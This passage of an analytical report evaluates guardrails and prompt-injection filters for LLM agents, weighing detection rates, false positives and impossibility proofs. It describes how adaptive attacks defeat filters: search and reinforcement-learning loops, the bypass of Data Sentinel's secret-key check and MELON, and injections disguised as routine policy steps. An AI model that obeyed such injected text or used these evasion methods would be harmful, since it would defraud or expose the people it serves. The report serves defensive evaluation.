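where a is the share of requests that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. When a is tiny, even a small f dominates the result. The same traffic on all three platforms gives:

| Per day | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped | 528 | 911 | 927 |
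| Attacks missed | 472 | 89 | 73 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 999 | 5,994 | 130,869 |
| Share of blocks that are attacks | 35% | 13% | 0.7% |

A company that moved from Platform 2 to Platform 3 would stop 16 more attacks a day but also block about 125,000 more harmless requests, roughly 7,800 for each extra attack stopped. The confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference in attacks stopped may be due to chance.

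Reviewing everything the filter blocks, at one minute per block, would take about 14 staff working eight-hour days on Platform 2 and about 275 on Platform 3. Reviewers on Platform 3 would see around 141 false alarms for every real attack, and I expect few of them would stay attentive at that ratio.

The share of blocks that are real attacks changes a lot with the traffic. The refund agent receives 200 attacks a month among only 10,000 harmless emails. Its filter stops 180 of the attacks and blocks 50 harmless emails, so 78% of its blocks are attacks. A company therefore needs to know how often people attack it, as well as a product's test scores, to work out how many of its alerts will be real.

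Accuracy, the share of all prompts that a filter classifies correctly, is also a poor measure when attacks are rare. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety reached 98.3% accuracy on a group of unfamiliar datasets but caught only 58.5% of the attacks in them. The published figures imply that attacks made up about 3% of the prompts, so a filter that approved everything would have been about 97% accurate.

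### What a false positive costs

A false positive can make an agent fail a whole task. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured this for agents that carry out instructions in a physical setting. The agent completed 61.87% of its safe tasks without a guardrail, and 45.15% with a guardrail that wrongly blocked 26.76% of them. When the guardrail also received the agent's camera image, false positives fell to 18.12% and completion rose to 50.67%.

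Both results almost exactly equal 61.87% multiplied by the share of tasks that the guardrail let through, so false positives account for practically all of the loss. Adding the image improved the result but also let more attacks past.

Each additional scan is another chance to block a harmless task. Microsoft lets customers scan an agent's traffic at four points. If each scan wrongly blocked 0.6% of harmless traffic, independently of the others, the four together would block 2.4% of harmless tasks. At 13.1% per scan, they would block 43%. In practice the scans would probably tend to block the same tasks, which would make the total smaller.

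False positives also depend on how suspicious the harmless requests look. Wang and colleagues found rates of up to 8.3% on ordinary instructions and up to 22.1% on 1,000 harmless prompts that sound toxic. A pharmacy or a security firm will receive many such requests from honest customers.

Wang and colleagues also measured delay and memory use, and no guardrail was best on every measure. Most added no more than half a second. GuardReasoner, which gave the best protection, was among the slowest and used the most memory. When the researchers averaged five normalised scores into one ranking, a classifier called Prompt Guard came first because it is small, fast and rarely blocks harmless prompts, even though about 60% of attacks got past it. That ranking may suit a company worried about rude replies, but it would be a bad way to choose protection for large payments.

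### Old attacks and new ones

Anyone can download JailbreakBench, so its prompts may end up in a filter's training data. The test is then contaminated, because the filter may recognise those prompts without being able to recognise others. A related problem is overfitting, in which a filter learns the peculiarities of known attacks rather than what makes them harmful, and so can miss attacks that look different.

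Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guard models on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Accuracy here counts both the attacks that a model blocks and the harmless prompts that it allows. Five of the ten show the pattern:

| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Accuracy, all harmless prompts |
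|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 88.0% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |

Qwen3Guard, the best model overall, scored 57.2 percentage points lower on new prompts than on public ones. The comparison is a little unfair because the public prompts include several hundred harmless ones. Leaving those out, Young's totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the public attacks and between 29% and 36% of the new ones. The margin of error on the new prompts, about 8 points either way, is far too small to explain the drop.

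The cause is less clear. Contamination, overfitting and harder new prompts would each produce this pattern, and Young concedes that the data can't show which explanation is right. The new prompts avoid openly harmful words and read like ordinary business or research questions, a style Young chose to try to defeat the filters. In one, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to get access to the vendor database. A real vendor might send the same message, so letting it through isn't obviously a mistake.

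Young recommends judging filters mainly by how little their scores drop on new prompts, which would favour Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. I don't find this convincing, because the two models with the smallest drops had low scores to begin with and also did worst on harmless prompts, getting more than a third of them wrong. Since 135 of the 145 new prompts are attacks, mistakes on harmless prompts barely lower a filter's score on the new set.

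A smaller experiment in *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of disguising a request. LlamaGuard-8B blocked 72% of 100 harmful requests written in plain English. When the researchers disguised the same requests, detection fell to 50% for those wrapped in a template, 20% for those embedded in computer code and 12% for those that were encoded. The harmful purpose hadn't changed, so the filter evidently relied a good deal on how harmful requests usually look. The drop is large, although the experiment covers only one filter and the researchers were making the case for their own.

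Direct evidence of contamination is rarer, because it usually has to come from the model's makers. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper on a small guard model, discloses that the model's training data overlaps with at least 21.3% of one well-known set of test prompts and 27.1% of a Russian prompt-injection test. The model caught 99.9% of attacks on the Russian test, but because of the overlap, that figure doesn't show how well it would do on Russian attacks it had never seen.

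New test prompts can still skew the scores if a language model writes them. Waibl and colleagues generated some of their test prompts with a Mistral model, and in their first run a small Mistral model used as a filter scored highest, at about 97%. They suspected that it was detecting traces of the related model's style. After they paraphrased the prompts, its score dropped to 94%, while no other filter's score changed materially.

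Young also found two guard models that sometimes answered harmful prompts instead of classifying them. Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Whether this causes harm depends on the software around the filter. The software should block the request if the filter's output is neither "safe" nor "unsafe", but a careless developer might block only requests labeled "unsafe".

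Young left out commercial services because their terms restrict adversarial testing, so we don't know whether scores for Bedrock, Prompt Shields or Model Armor would drop as much. But Unit 42's 91% and 92% also come from public jailbreaks, so it would be unwise to expect the same rates on new ones.

### Tests that name the cloud services

The most favourable results are in Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*. The consultancy tested nine products at their default settings, including those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Its first test used a public dataset in which a third of the prompts were malicious, and all three cloud services had an F1 score above 80%. F1 combines precision, the share of blocks that are attacks, with recall, the share of attacks that the filter blocks:

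F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Microsoft's filter blocked no legitimate prompts, while Amazon's caught more malicious prompts than Microsoft's or Google's. Wavestone then ran an automated attack tool against all three services, and each blocked 95% to 97% of its prompts. Amazon's and Google's filters caught more attacks at higher sensitivity settings but also blocked more harmless prompts.

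An F1 score above 80% can drop sharply when attacks are rarer, because precision depends on how common they are. A filter with Unit 42's rates for Platform 3 would have an F1 score of about 85% on Wavestone's mix of prompts, but about 1% on the million requests a day described above.

Enkrypt AI (2025) reported much worse results from 2,160 attack attempts against filters from Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, with Microsoft's and Meta's letting more than half of the threats through. The announcement gives no rate for Amazon and no false positive rates. Enkrypt sells guardrails, and it offers the full report, *When Guardrails Bend*, to potential customers who want to learn about gaps in rival products. I would put little weight on the exact figure, but it is a reason to test Microsoft's filter before relying on it.

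Academic tests of the named services are scarce. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui et al., 2025) compared filters for harmful content in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. It scored them by AUPRC, which averages a filter's precision over all levels of strictness, and a perfect filter scores 100. On general safety prompts, Model Armor scored 79.1 in English and 72.5 in the Southeast Asian languages. Azure AI Content Safety scored 80.0 and 74.5, and Qwen3Guard, the best open guard model, scored 94.1 and 90.6.

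Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with Google, so bias against Google is unlikely to explain Model Armor's score. The measure may be somewhat unfair to the cloud services, though, because they report a few broad risk levels while the open models give finely graded probabilities. The drop outside English is easier to interpret because it compares each filter's scores with its own scores in English. Neither Google nor Microsoft lists any of the seven languages as tested.

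### Why the same filter scores so differently

In Wavestone's test, an open product called LLM Guard classed every prompt as harmless. When Waibl and colleagues tested it on jailbreaks, it caught about 63% of them but also blocked about half of the harmless requests. The same product can evidently behave very differently depending on how the tester sets it up and what they send it.

Testers disagree about what a filter should block. Waibl and colleagues disguised harmless requests the way jailbreaks are disguised, and labelled them harmless because answering them would hurt nobody. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, caught 95.3% of the jailbreaks but also blocked 81.9% of these disguised harmless requests. PIGuard, an open detector, blocked 58.5% of them, but on two collections of prompt injections it blocked only 0.3% of the harmless prompts and caught 92.1% of the attacks. A vendor could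 reasonably reply that someone who disguises a harmless request is likely probing the system, so blocking them does little harm.

A guardrail's score also depends on the types of harm tested. An entry called "analyze-text" in the BELLS-O results is probably Azure AI Content Safety, whose text-scanning function has that name. In a single run, it caught 52.9% of harmful requests overall. It caught 93% of the sexual requests and 90% of those involving hate speech or self-harm, but only 13% of those about invading privacy and 7% of those about cybercrime. Microsoft's content filter has no category for privacy or cybercrime, so it seems to work fairly well on the harms it was built to detect and poorly on others. It would therefore score very low on a test made up mostly of hacking requests.

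Setup can matter just as much. Google's open ShieldGemma models blocked far too many harmless prompts in *TRACE* (2026), a test of 18 guard models. In BELLS-O, the smallest ShieldGemma blocked no harmless prompts but caught only 18.3% of the harmful ones. Young found that the accuracy of that smallest model ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the wording of its classification instructions. Tasawong and colleagues found that two guard models worked best when they blocked anything with an estimated risk above roughly 10%, rather than the usual 50%.

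Waibl and colleagues point out that an earlier index of 24 guardrails came from a vendor whose own products topped most of the categories. The researchers sell no guardrails, and they report false positives, delay and cost alongside detection rates. The best filters they tested caught about 95% of plainly worded harmful requests and blocked fewer than 1% of harmless ones. These conditions are probably the most favorable a filter will get, since the researchers left out borderline requests and didn't disguise the harmful ones in that part of the test.

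## What happens when the attacker adapts to the guardrail?

Most of the tests so far used fixed attacks, but a fraudster who keeps rewording an email to the refund agent learns a little from each result about what the filter and the model let through.

### Twelve defences under attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, including Google's Model Armor. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the researchers achieved rates above 90% against most of the twelve. The researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, among other places, so hostility to Google is unlikely to explain the results. They presented the paper at USENIX Security in 2026.

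Nasr and colleagues criticise developers for testing LLM defences against a fixed list of old attacks, or against a generic attack program that nobody has adapted to the defence in question. Image-recognition researchers made the same mistake earlier. They published many defences against pictures altered to fool a classifier, and simple variants of known attacks kept breaking those defences. Nasr and colleagues think LLM defences are now tested less well than image defences were a decade ago.

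All their attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores how well it worked, keeps the most promising attempts and uses them to write the next ones. They ran this loop in four ways:

- **Gradients.** A program uses the model's internal calculations to work out which changes of wording bring it closer to the forbidden output. This is unreliable for text, and the researchers used it against only one defence.
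- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacking model writes a candidate, sees the response and a score, and tries again for five rounds. Over 32 such sessions per target, training adjusts the attacking model towards whatever scored well.
- **Search.** One language model rewrites the best earlier attempts and another grades the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries to the target.
- **People.** More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and the system told them whether each attempt had worked.

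| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% to 99% |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% to 94% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; MELON 76% to 95% |

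These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested each one with its own procedure. The version of Spotlighting they tested marks text with special delimiters, whereas Microsoft's service re-encodes whole documents, so the result may not apply to that service. They also left out designs in which the agent commits to a plan before reading any outside text, because their attacks would fail against those designs in most of the chosen scenarios.

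The attack on Data Sentinel shows how an attacker can adapt to a guardrail. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has presumably taken control, so Data Sentinel flags it. The attacker's crude early attempts all failed. Midway through training, a few partly worked, and the attacker quickly refined them into text that redefined the words of the task but still let the model repeat the key, so Data Sentinel did not flag it.

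MELON runs the agent a second time with a different, hidden request and checks for tool calls that appear in both runs. On one model, a search-based attack got past it 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, and 95% of the time once the attacker had read the paper and the code.

Automated scores can exaggerate results like these. Against StruQ, one attacker learned that repeating a string many times made the model likely to echo it, which earned a high score but did not show whether the defence worked. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

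### What the four detectors stopped

Of the defenses in the study, the four filters are most like a provider-level guardrail, and one of them, Model Armor, is one. The other three are small open classifiers that their developers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The researchers tested all four in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent reads messages and calendars and can send email or change files. All the attacks are indirect injections, in which the attacker plants text in something the agent reads.

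With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the results were:

| Filter | Scenarios lost to one well-known attack template | Scenarios lost to adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

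The search won a scenario if any of up to 800 queries worked. The median leaves out scenarios where the search never succeeded.

PIGuard blocked every attack that used the old template, but the search still succeeded in 71% of scenarios. A company that had tested PIGuard only on the template would have measured an attack success rate of zero. Even against the template, Model Armor only reduced the attack success rate from 30% to 28%.

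The filters that stopped more attacks also disrupted more ordinary work. The agent completed about 20% fewer tasks with Model Armor than with no filter, and almost 50% fewer with PIGuard. Yet in tests by Waibl and colleagues, PIGuard blocked only 0.3% of the harmless prompts in two collections. An agent's ordinary work may trigger a filter more often because it involves reading many emails and notes in which people ask each other to do things. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters' modest protection would remain after tuning them to acceptable false positive rates.

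Model Armor's benefit also depended on the model behind it. It reduced the share of lost scenarios from 100% to 90% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 75% to 56% on GPT-5 Mini, from 100% to 82% on Llama 3.3, and from 96% to 82% on MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections. It thus prevented between a tenth and a quarter of the attacker's wins. It also slowed the attacker down, but always by less than a factor of two.

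### Attacks that look like office routine

Many of the successful injections presented the attacker's goal as a routine step that the agent had to complete before it could finish the user's task, such as sending a notification that company policy supposedly required. These injections contained no threats, strange encoding or demands that the agent ignore its instructions. Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, doesn't help much here because the attacker's step appears necessary to fulfill that request.

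A filter has trouble with attacks written in ordinary words. Suppose a customer writes to the refund agent, "Please copy our accounts department when you confirm." If the address belongs to the customer's employer, the email is harmless. If the thread concerns somebody else's order, the same request could leak a stranger's details. A filter that sees only the text has no information about who owns the address or whose order it is, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

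The filter could flag every email that asks for an extra step. But if 4% (an invented figure) of the 10,000 harmless emails the agent receives each month do that, the filter would block 400 emails from honest customers, up from 50 now. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the detectors can't catch these injections without a significant rise in false positives. In their tests, the detectors already produced more false positives than other defences did.

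### People against the machine

The researchers had results from both human participants and the automated search for 29 combinations of scenario, defence and model. The search succeeded in 69% of them after 800 queries, while the humans, counted as one team, succeeded in all 29.

The comparison favours the humans, because up to 500 people attempted each scenario and the search ran only once. Individually, the humans did less well. Three people attempted all 29 combinations, and the best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, while the other two did worse than it. But the collective figure is the relevant one for a company that many people have a reason to attack. A refund agent that pays out $10,000 has to withstand its best attacker, and a method that works will probably spread.

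In one of the competition's challenges, 9.3% of submissions worked against an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Flash agent and 23.8% worked when PromptGuard was protecting it. This is probably because different people attempted the two versions, or because entrants had learned from one before trying the other, rather than because PromptGuard made the agent easier to attack. The share of submissions that succeed in an open contest is therefore a poor measure of a filter, since it can be low for a weak product if most entrants are beginners.

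### Would the same attack work on a real customer's system?

The automated attacker got feedback that a fraudster wouldn't normally get. After each attempt, it saw the detector's verdict and confidence score, along with the agent's output. The researchers note that if the attacker had learned only whether each attempt succeeded, the search would have become close to random guessing. A fraudster who emails the refund agent gets a reply, a refund or no response. The attacker who sent €0.02 to a Bunq customer would have seen even less, because the assistant's answer goes to the victim.

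Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes a similar point about its own adaptive tests. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

However, a fraudster can get much of the missing feedback elsewhere, because the guardrail is a public product. Anyone with a cloud account can rent Model Armor, put a model behind it and rewrite an email privately until it gets through. The providers' terms may forbid this, but they won't deter someone already planning a fraud. The filter's behaviour is the easiest part to reproduce, but the copy won't be exact, because the attacker still has to guess which settings, model and system prompt the company uses.

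The attack is more practical than its budget of 800 queries suggests. Against Model Armor on Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of the successful searches needed 22 queries or fewer. Twenty-two strange emails from one customer in an afternoon should attract attention, but they would be harder to notice among more than 10,000 emails if the attacker spread them over a month and several addresses.

The age of the results is a better reason for caution. They describe Model Armor as it was in 2025, before several updates, including one in November 2026 aimed at indirect injections. The 90% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of today's figure, which could be much lower, but Google has published no detection rate to replace it. The tested models are also old. The researchers skipped AgentDojo's banking tasks because they considered them less realistic for agents at the time, so the study has no result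 for payments, the refund company's biggest concern.

### Why assume such a strong attacker?

Nasr and colleagues justify giving the attacker generous conditions with a principle from cryptography that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. A tester should assume that the attacker knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power. Otherwise the defence may do well only because the tester didn't try hard enough. They accept that a defence can rely on the resources an attack requires, as encryption does, but breaking good encryption takes more computation than anyone has. A filter that can be broken with a day on rented processors does not offer comparable protection.

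Their stated aim is to find out whether a defence can be broken at all, and they don't try to measure how hard that is. The difficulty matters to a company deciding what to spend on security. If an attack on the refund agent took a skilled team a month and could win at most a $149 refund, hardly anyone would bother, and a breakable filter would be enough. The strong-attacker assumption fits best where one success is worth a lot or a working attack can be reused many times. Large refunds and customer databases meet both conditions.

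A single successful attack proves that a defence can fail, but passing many tests doesn't prove that it will stop an untested attack. The researchers therefore recommend that developers try hard to break their own defences, include human attackers who know how those defences work, and treat automated attacks as a minimum. They say that combining several guardrails didn't stop their attacks either. They still consider detectors a "useful—but limited—component" of a wider defence, because detectors are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attackers.

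### Learning from each refusal

An attacker with 15 attempts might succeed more often than one with a single attempt through luck alone. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes this luck from learning. In its 21 scenarios, a model does a job, such as drafting support replies or reviewing expenses, and an attacking model controls some of the text that model reads. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and remembers the earlier ones, while the defending model starts afresh each round, as a refund agent would if it handled every email separately.

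The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders, in 945 contests. The attack success rate here is the share of contests in which the attacker had succeeded by a given round:

| By round | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
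| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher final figures of 8.3% to 19.0%. In both versions, all three models would have looked almost perfectly safe in a test that stopped after the first round, and the rates were still rising when the contests ended.

To test whether memory was responsible, the researchers gave some attackers in three scenarios no record of their earlier attempts. These attackers won none of 36 contests, while attackers with a memory and the same limit of 15 attempts won 13 of 36. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender had approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but 11 wins against none is still a large difference. The sample is small, and the true success rate without memory could be as high as about 10%. Even so, most of the danger in these scenarios evidently came from attackers learning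 from their earlier attempts.

A company can't infer its own risk from the 8% to 17% averages, because the attacker's success rate varied widely between jobs. In the scenario most like the refund agent, a model drafted replies to support tickets, one of which the attacker wrote. The attacker tried to get a forbidden referral code into any reply and succeeded in 30 of 45 contests. A reply to the attacker's own ticket counted, so some of these successes would have harmed nobody else. When the model reviewed expense claims instead, the attacker got a false approval in only 2 of 45 contests.

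An attack that succeeds once usually keeps working on the same model. The researchers replayed 62 successful attacks, which worked again in 67% of trials against the original model but in only 12% against the other two. However, attacks developed on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials. A fraudster who finds an email that works can therefore probably use it to get money more than once.

Giving the defending model a memory of earlier rounds cut the attack success rate from 57% of contests to 31% across three scenarios. Model Armor has no such memory, so the company would have to link a fraudster's emails to one another itself.

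Jain and colleagues tested models without a cloud filter, and the models wrote out decisions but didn't carry them out. Another experiment suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), an adaptive attacker needed at most 50 queries to find an attack that always beat the best single prompt-based defence on GPT-4.1-mini. Against Claude Sonnet 5, 900 queries produced no successful attack. Different models wrote the two sets of attacks, so that may explain some of the difference. The winning attack on GPT-4.1-mini also stopped working later, and the researchers couldn't identify why.

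### One attempt, a hundred attempts

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The test came from Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems. It measured a model's defences, so the results don't apply directly to Bedrock Guardrails, Prompt Shields or Model Armor. They do show that a reported success rate can depend heavily on the number of attempts, here by a factor of 50 or more.

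Suppose the refund agent resists attacks as well as Opus 4.7 did, and its 200 monthly attacks come from two new fraudsters a month making 100 attempts each. Over a year, 24 fraudsters, each with a 5.5% chance of success, would succeed about 1.3 times. At $10,000 per success, the company would lose about $1,100 a month, close to the $1,000 it was willing to lose. But a fraudster whose email has worked will send it again. If each successful fraudster repeats the email ten times before anybody notices, and repeats work 67% of the time, as in the replay experiment, each success leads to nearly eight refunds and the expected loss rises to about $8,500 a month. This estimate is rough because it combines numbers from unrelated tests, but repeats clearly account for more of the loss than first successes.

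Anthropic has since retired that benchmark because its models were scoring at or near the maximum. The replacement came from a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. It contains 1,130 attacks that worked on many models. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that single attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic benefits from this comparison, and the attackers draw on a fixed set of attacks, so they keep trying but don't adapt. Still, a tenfold gap between two leading models is much larger than the effect of any filter in AgentDojo, so the refund company may gain more from changing its model than from changing its guardrail.

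Figures like these go out of date within months. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on it through a graphical interface had a 78.6% chance of success by the 200th attempt without safeguards, and 57.1% with them. By July, an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario could succeed against Opus 5 in only one of 14 graphical scenarios.

### What a filter adds to a strong model

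Anthropic also runs filters of its own, which it calls probes. They inspect what a tool returns, such as a web page, before the model acts on it, and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. That is roughly the job of a cloud guardrail on an agent's tool responses, so the results with and without probes are informative. In 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, the models (using extended reasoning) did as follows:

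| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios lost, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios lost, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |

The probes stopped about 70% of the otherwise successful attempts on three of the models. They stopped very few on Mythos 5, where the number of scenarios the attacker won even rose, probably by chance. On Opus 5, the attacker succeeded in only 0.18% of attempts but won a tenth of the scenarios at least once. The test may also overstate how well the probes work, because the attacking program had practised on earlier models before Anthropic used it on these. An attacker who studied the probes themselves might do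 better.

How well safeguards hold up against an adaptive attacker depends heavily on their quality. Anthropic tested its browser extension, running the older model Opus 4.5, against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. The original safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%.

Anthropic's best result comes from combining the probes with a second filter that blocks dangerous actions. Professional attackers beat Opus 5 in 11 of 129 browser scenarios without these safeguards and in none with them. This seems to contradict the finding by Nasr and colleagues that stacking guardrails doesn't help. The difference may be partly because the second filter judges the agent's next action, which an attacker can't disguise as easily as an email. Anthropic's attackers also had only ten attempts per scenario,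 while the typical successful search against Model Armor needed 22.

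## Is there a limit to how good a guardrail can get?

When an attack gets past a filter, the provider can add it to the training data and release a better version. If this could eventually stop every attack, a company could wait for a filter good enough to guard its refunds. Several researchers have recently published proofs that no filter can be complete. The proofs establish less than their titles suggest, but they help explain where filters fail and where they can work well.

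### Vassilev's proof

One of the proofs comes from NIST. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics. NIST presents the new result as showing that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt.

Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's theorem, which concerns the length of computer programs. A very short program can print a million zeros, but any program that prints a million random digits has to contain more or less all of them.

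The proof treats a system's guardrails as a single checker. The checker receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. The argument has five steps:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because an attacker can always make one longer by adding harmless text.
2. Pick a large number n. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. For infinitely many forbidden prompts, then, every program that prints them is longer than n bits.
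3. Now write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. It stops when the checker accepts a proof that some prompt needs a program longer than n bits, and it prints that prompt.
4. This search program is short. Most of it stays the same whatever n is, and writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits.
5. If the search ever succeeded, a short program would have printed a prompt that no short program can print. That is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds.

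Suppose the fixed part of the search program takes 1 million bits and n is 1 billion. Writing n takes 30 bits, so the whole program has 1,000,030 bits and can't print anything that requires a program longer than 1 billion bits. Infinitely many forbidden prompts require a program longer than that, but the checker can't confirm this for any of them.

Vassilev then concludes, in one sentence, that some hostile prompts will evade any policy. This step is much weaker than the rest. The checker can't confirm how long a program must be to print a prompt, but a filter can block the prompt without that information. Suppose a filter blocks every message containing the word "refund". It forbids infinitely many messages, so the proof applies to it, and no checker can confirm how complex the most complex of those messages are. The filter would be useless to the refund company, but it would still block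 every message it forbids.

Real guardrails also don't depend on proofs. A classifier blocks messages that look suspicious, and its decisions can be correct without being provable. Vassilev's conclusion may well be true of the filters on sale today, but experiments, such as the attacks by Nasr and colleagues, are better evidence for it.

Even if the conclusion is right, it establishes only that a successful prompt exists, not how many exist or how long an attacker would need to find one. Vassilev points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to construct such a prompt, and takes this as a reason to keep strengthening filters.

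### What a filter can't decide

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a result that applies more directly to filters. A filter is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Meeting only one of these conditions is easy, since a filter can block everything or nothing. If a model can produce every possible text, an exact filter exists if and only if some algorithm can always decide whether a given text is forbidden.

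An algorithm can correctly check any output against a list of banned phrases, but no algorithm can do the same for a rule like "never write a program that exposes the secret keys". *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote. A filter that classified all such programs correctly could also tell whether any given program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

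Attackers rarely need number theory, and these hard cases are rare unless someone constructs them. In Pérez-Acle's simulations, the difficulty came from programs designed to defeat the checker rather than from the 2.2 million random ones. Amer and colleagues also stress that their theorem sets no minimum error rate on ordinary traffic. For any fixed pattern of traffic, some filter blocks everything forbidden while wrongly blocking an arbitrarily small share of harmless text, but attackers don't stick to a fixed pattern.

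A limit on output length also changes the result, because the forbidden outputs would form a finite list, and a filter containing that list would be exact. The obstacle is then the size of the list. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word messages, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Exact control is much easier when the harm is an action that software can observe and stop. For example, the payment code blocks a refund above the order value.

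*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on defences that rewrite prompts. If similar prompts get similar rewrites and safe prompts pass unchanged, some prompts exactly on the border between safe and unsafe must also pass unchanged. A computer has checked the proof, but it doesn't cover filters that reject prompts outright, as Bedrock Guardrails, Prompt Shields and Model Armor mainly do.

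### A small filter in front of a large model

In practice, the filter is also usually much less capable than the model behind it, because it has to inspect every message without adding much delay or cost. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) note in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that the newest Llama Guard has about 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and that leading models are significantly larger. A filter as capable as the model would cost about as much to run. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), points out that someone would then have to work out how to align the filter too.

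An attacker can look for text that the model understands and the filter doesn't. Ball and colleagues prove, under common cryptographic assumptions, that this attack can defeat any filter that runs much faster than the model. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until a computer has done a certain amount of work. If reading the message takes more work than the filter can do but less than the model can, the filter can't distinguish the hidden request from a harmless prompt.

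The theorem shows that such a filter can't protect some models. The proof uses a special model that solves puzzles and follows the instructions inside them. Ball and colleagues argue that this example is enough, because a filter built without access to a model's internals should work for every model. Their argument is a fair objection to a universal guarantee, but a customer only needs the filter to work for the model they use. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem by reporting that the results should hold for any filter-based system.

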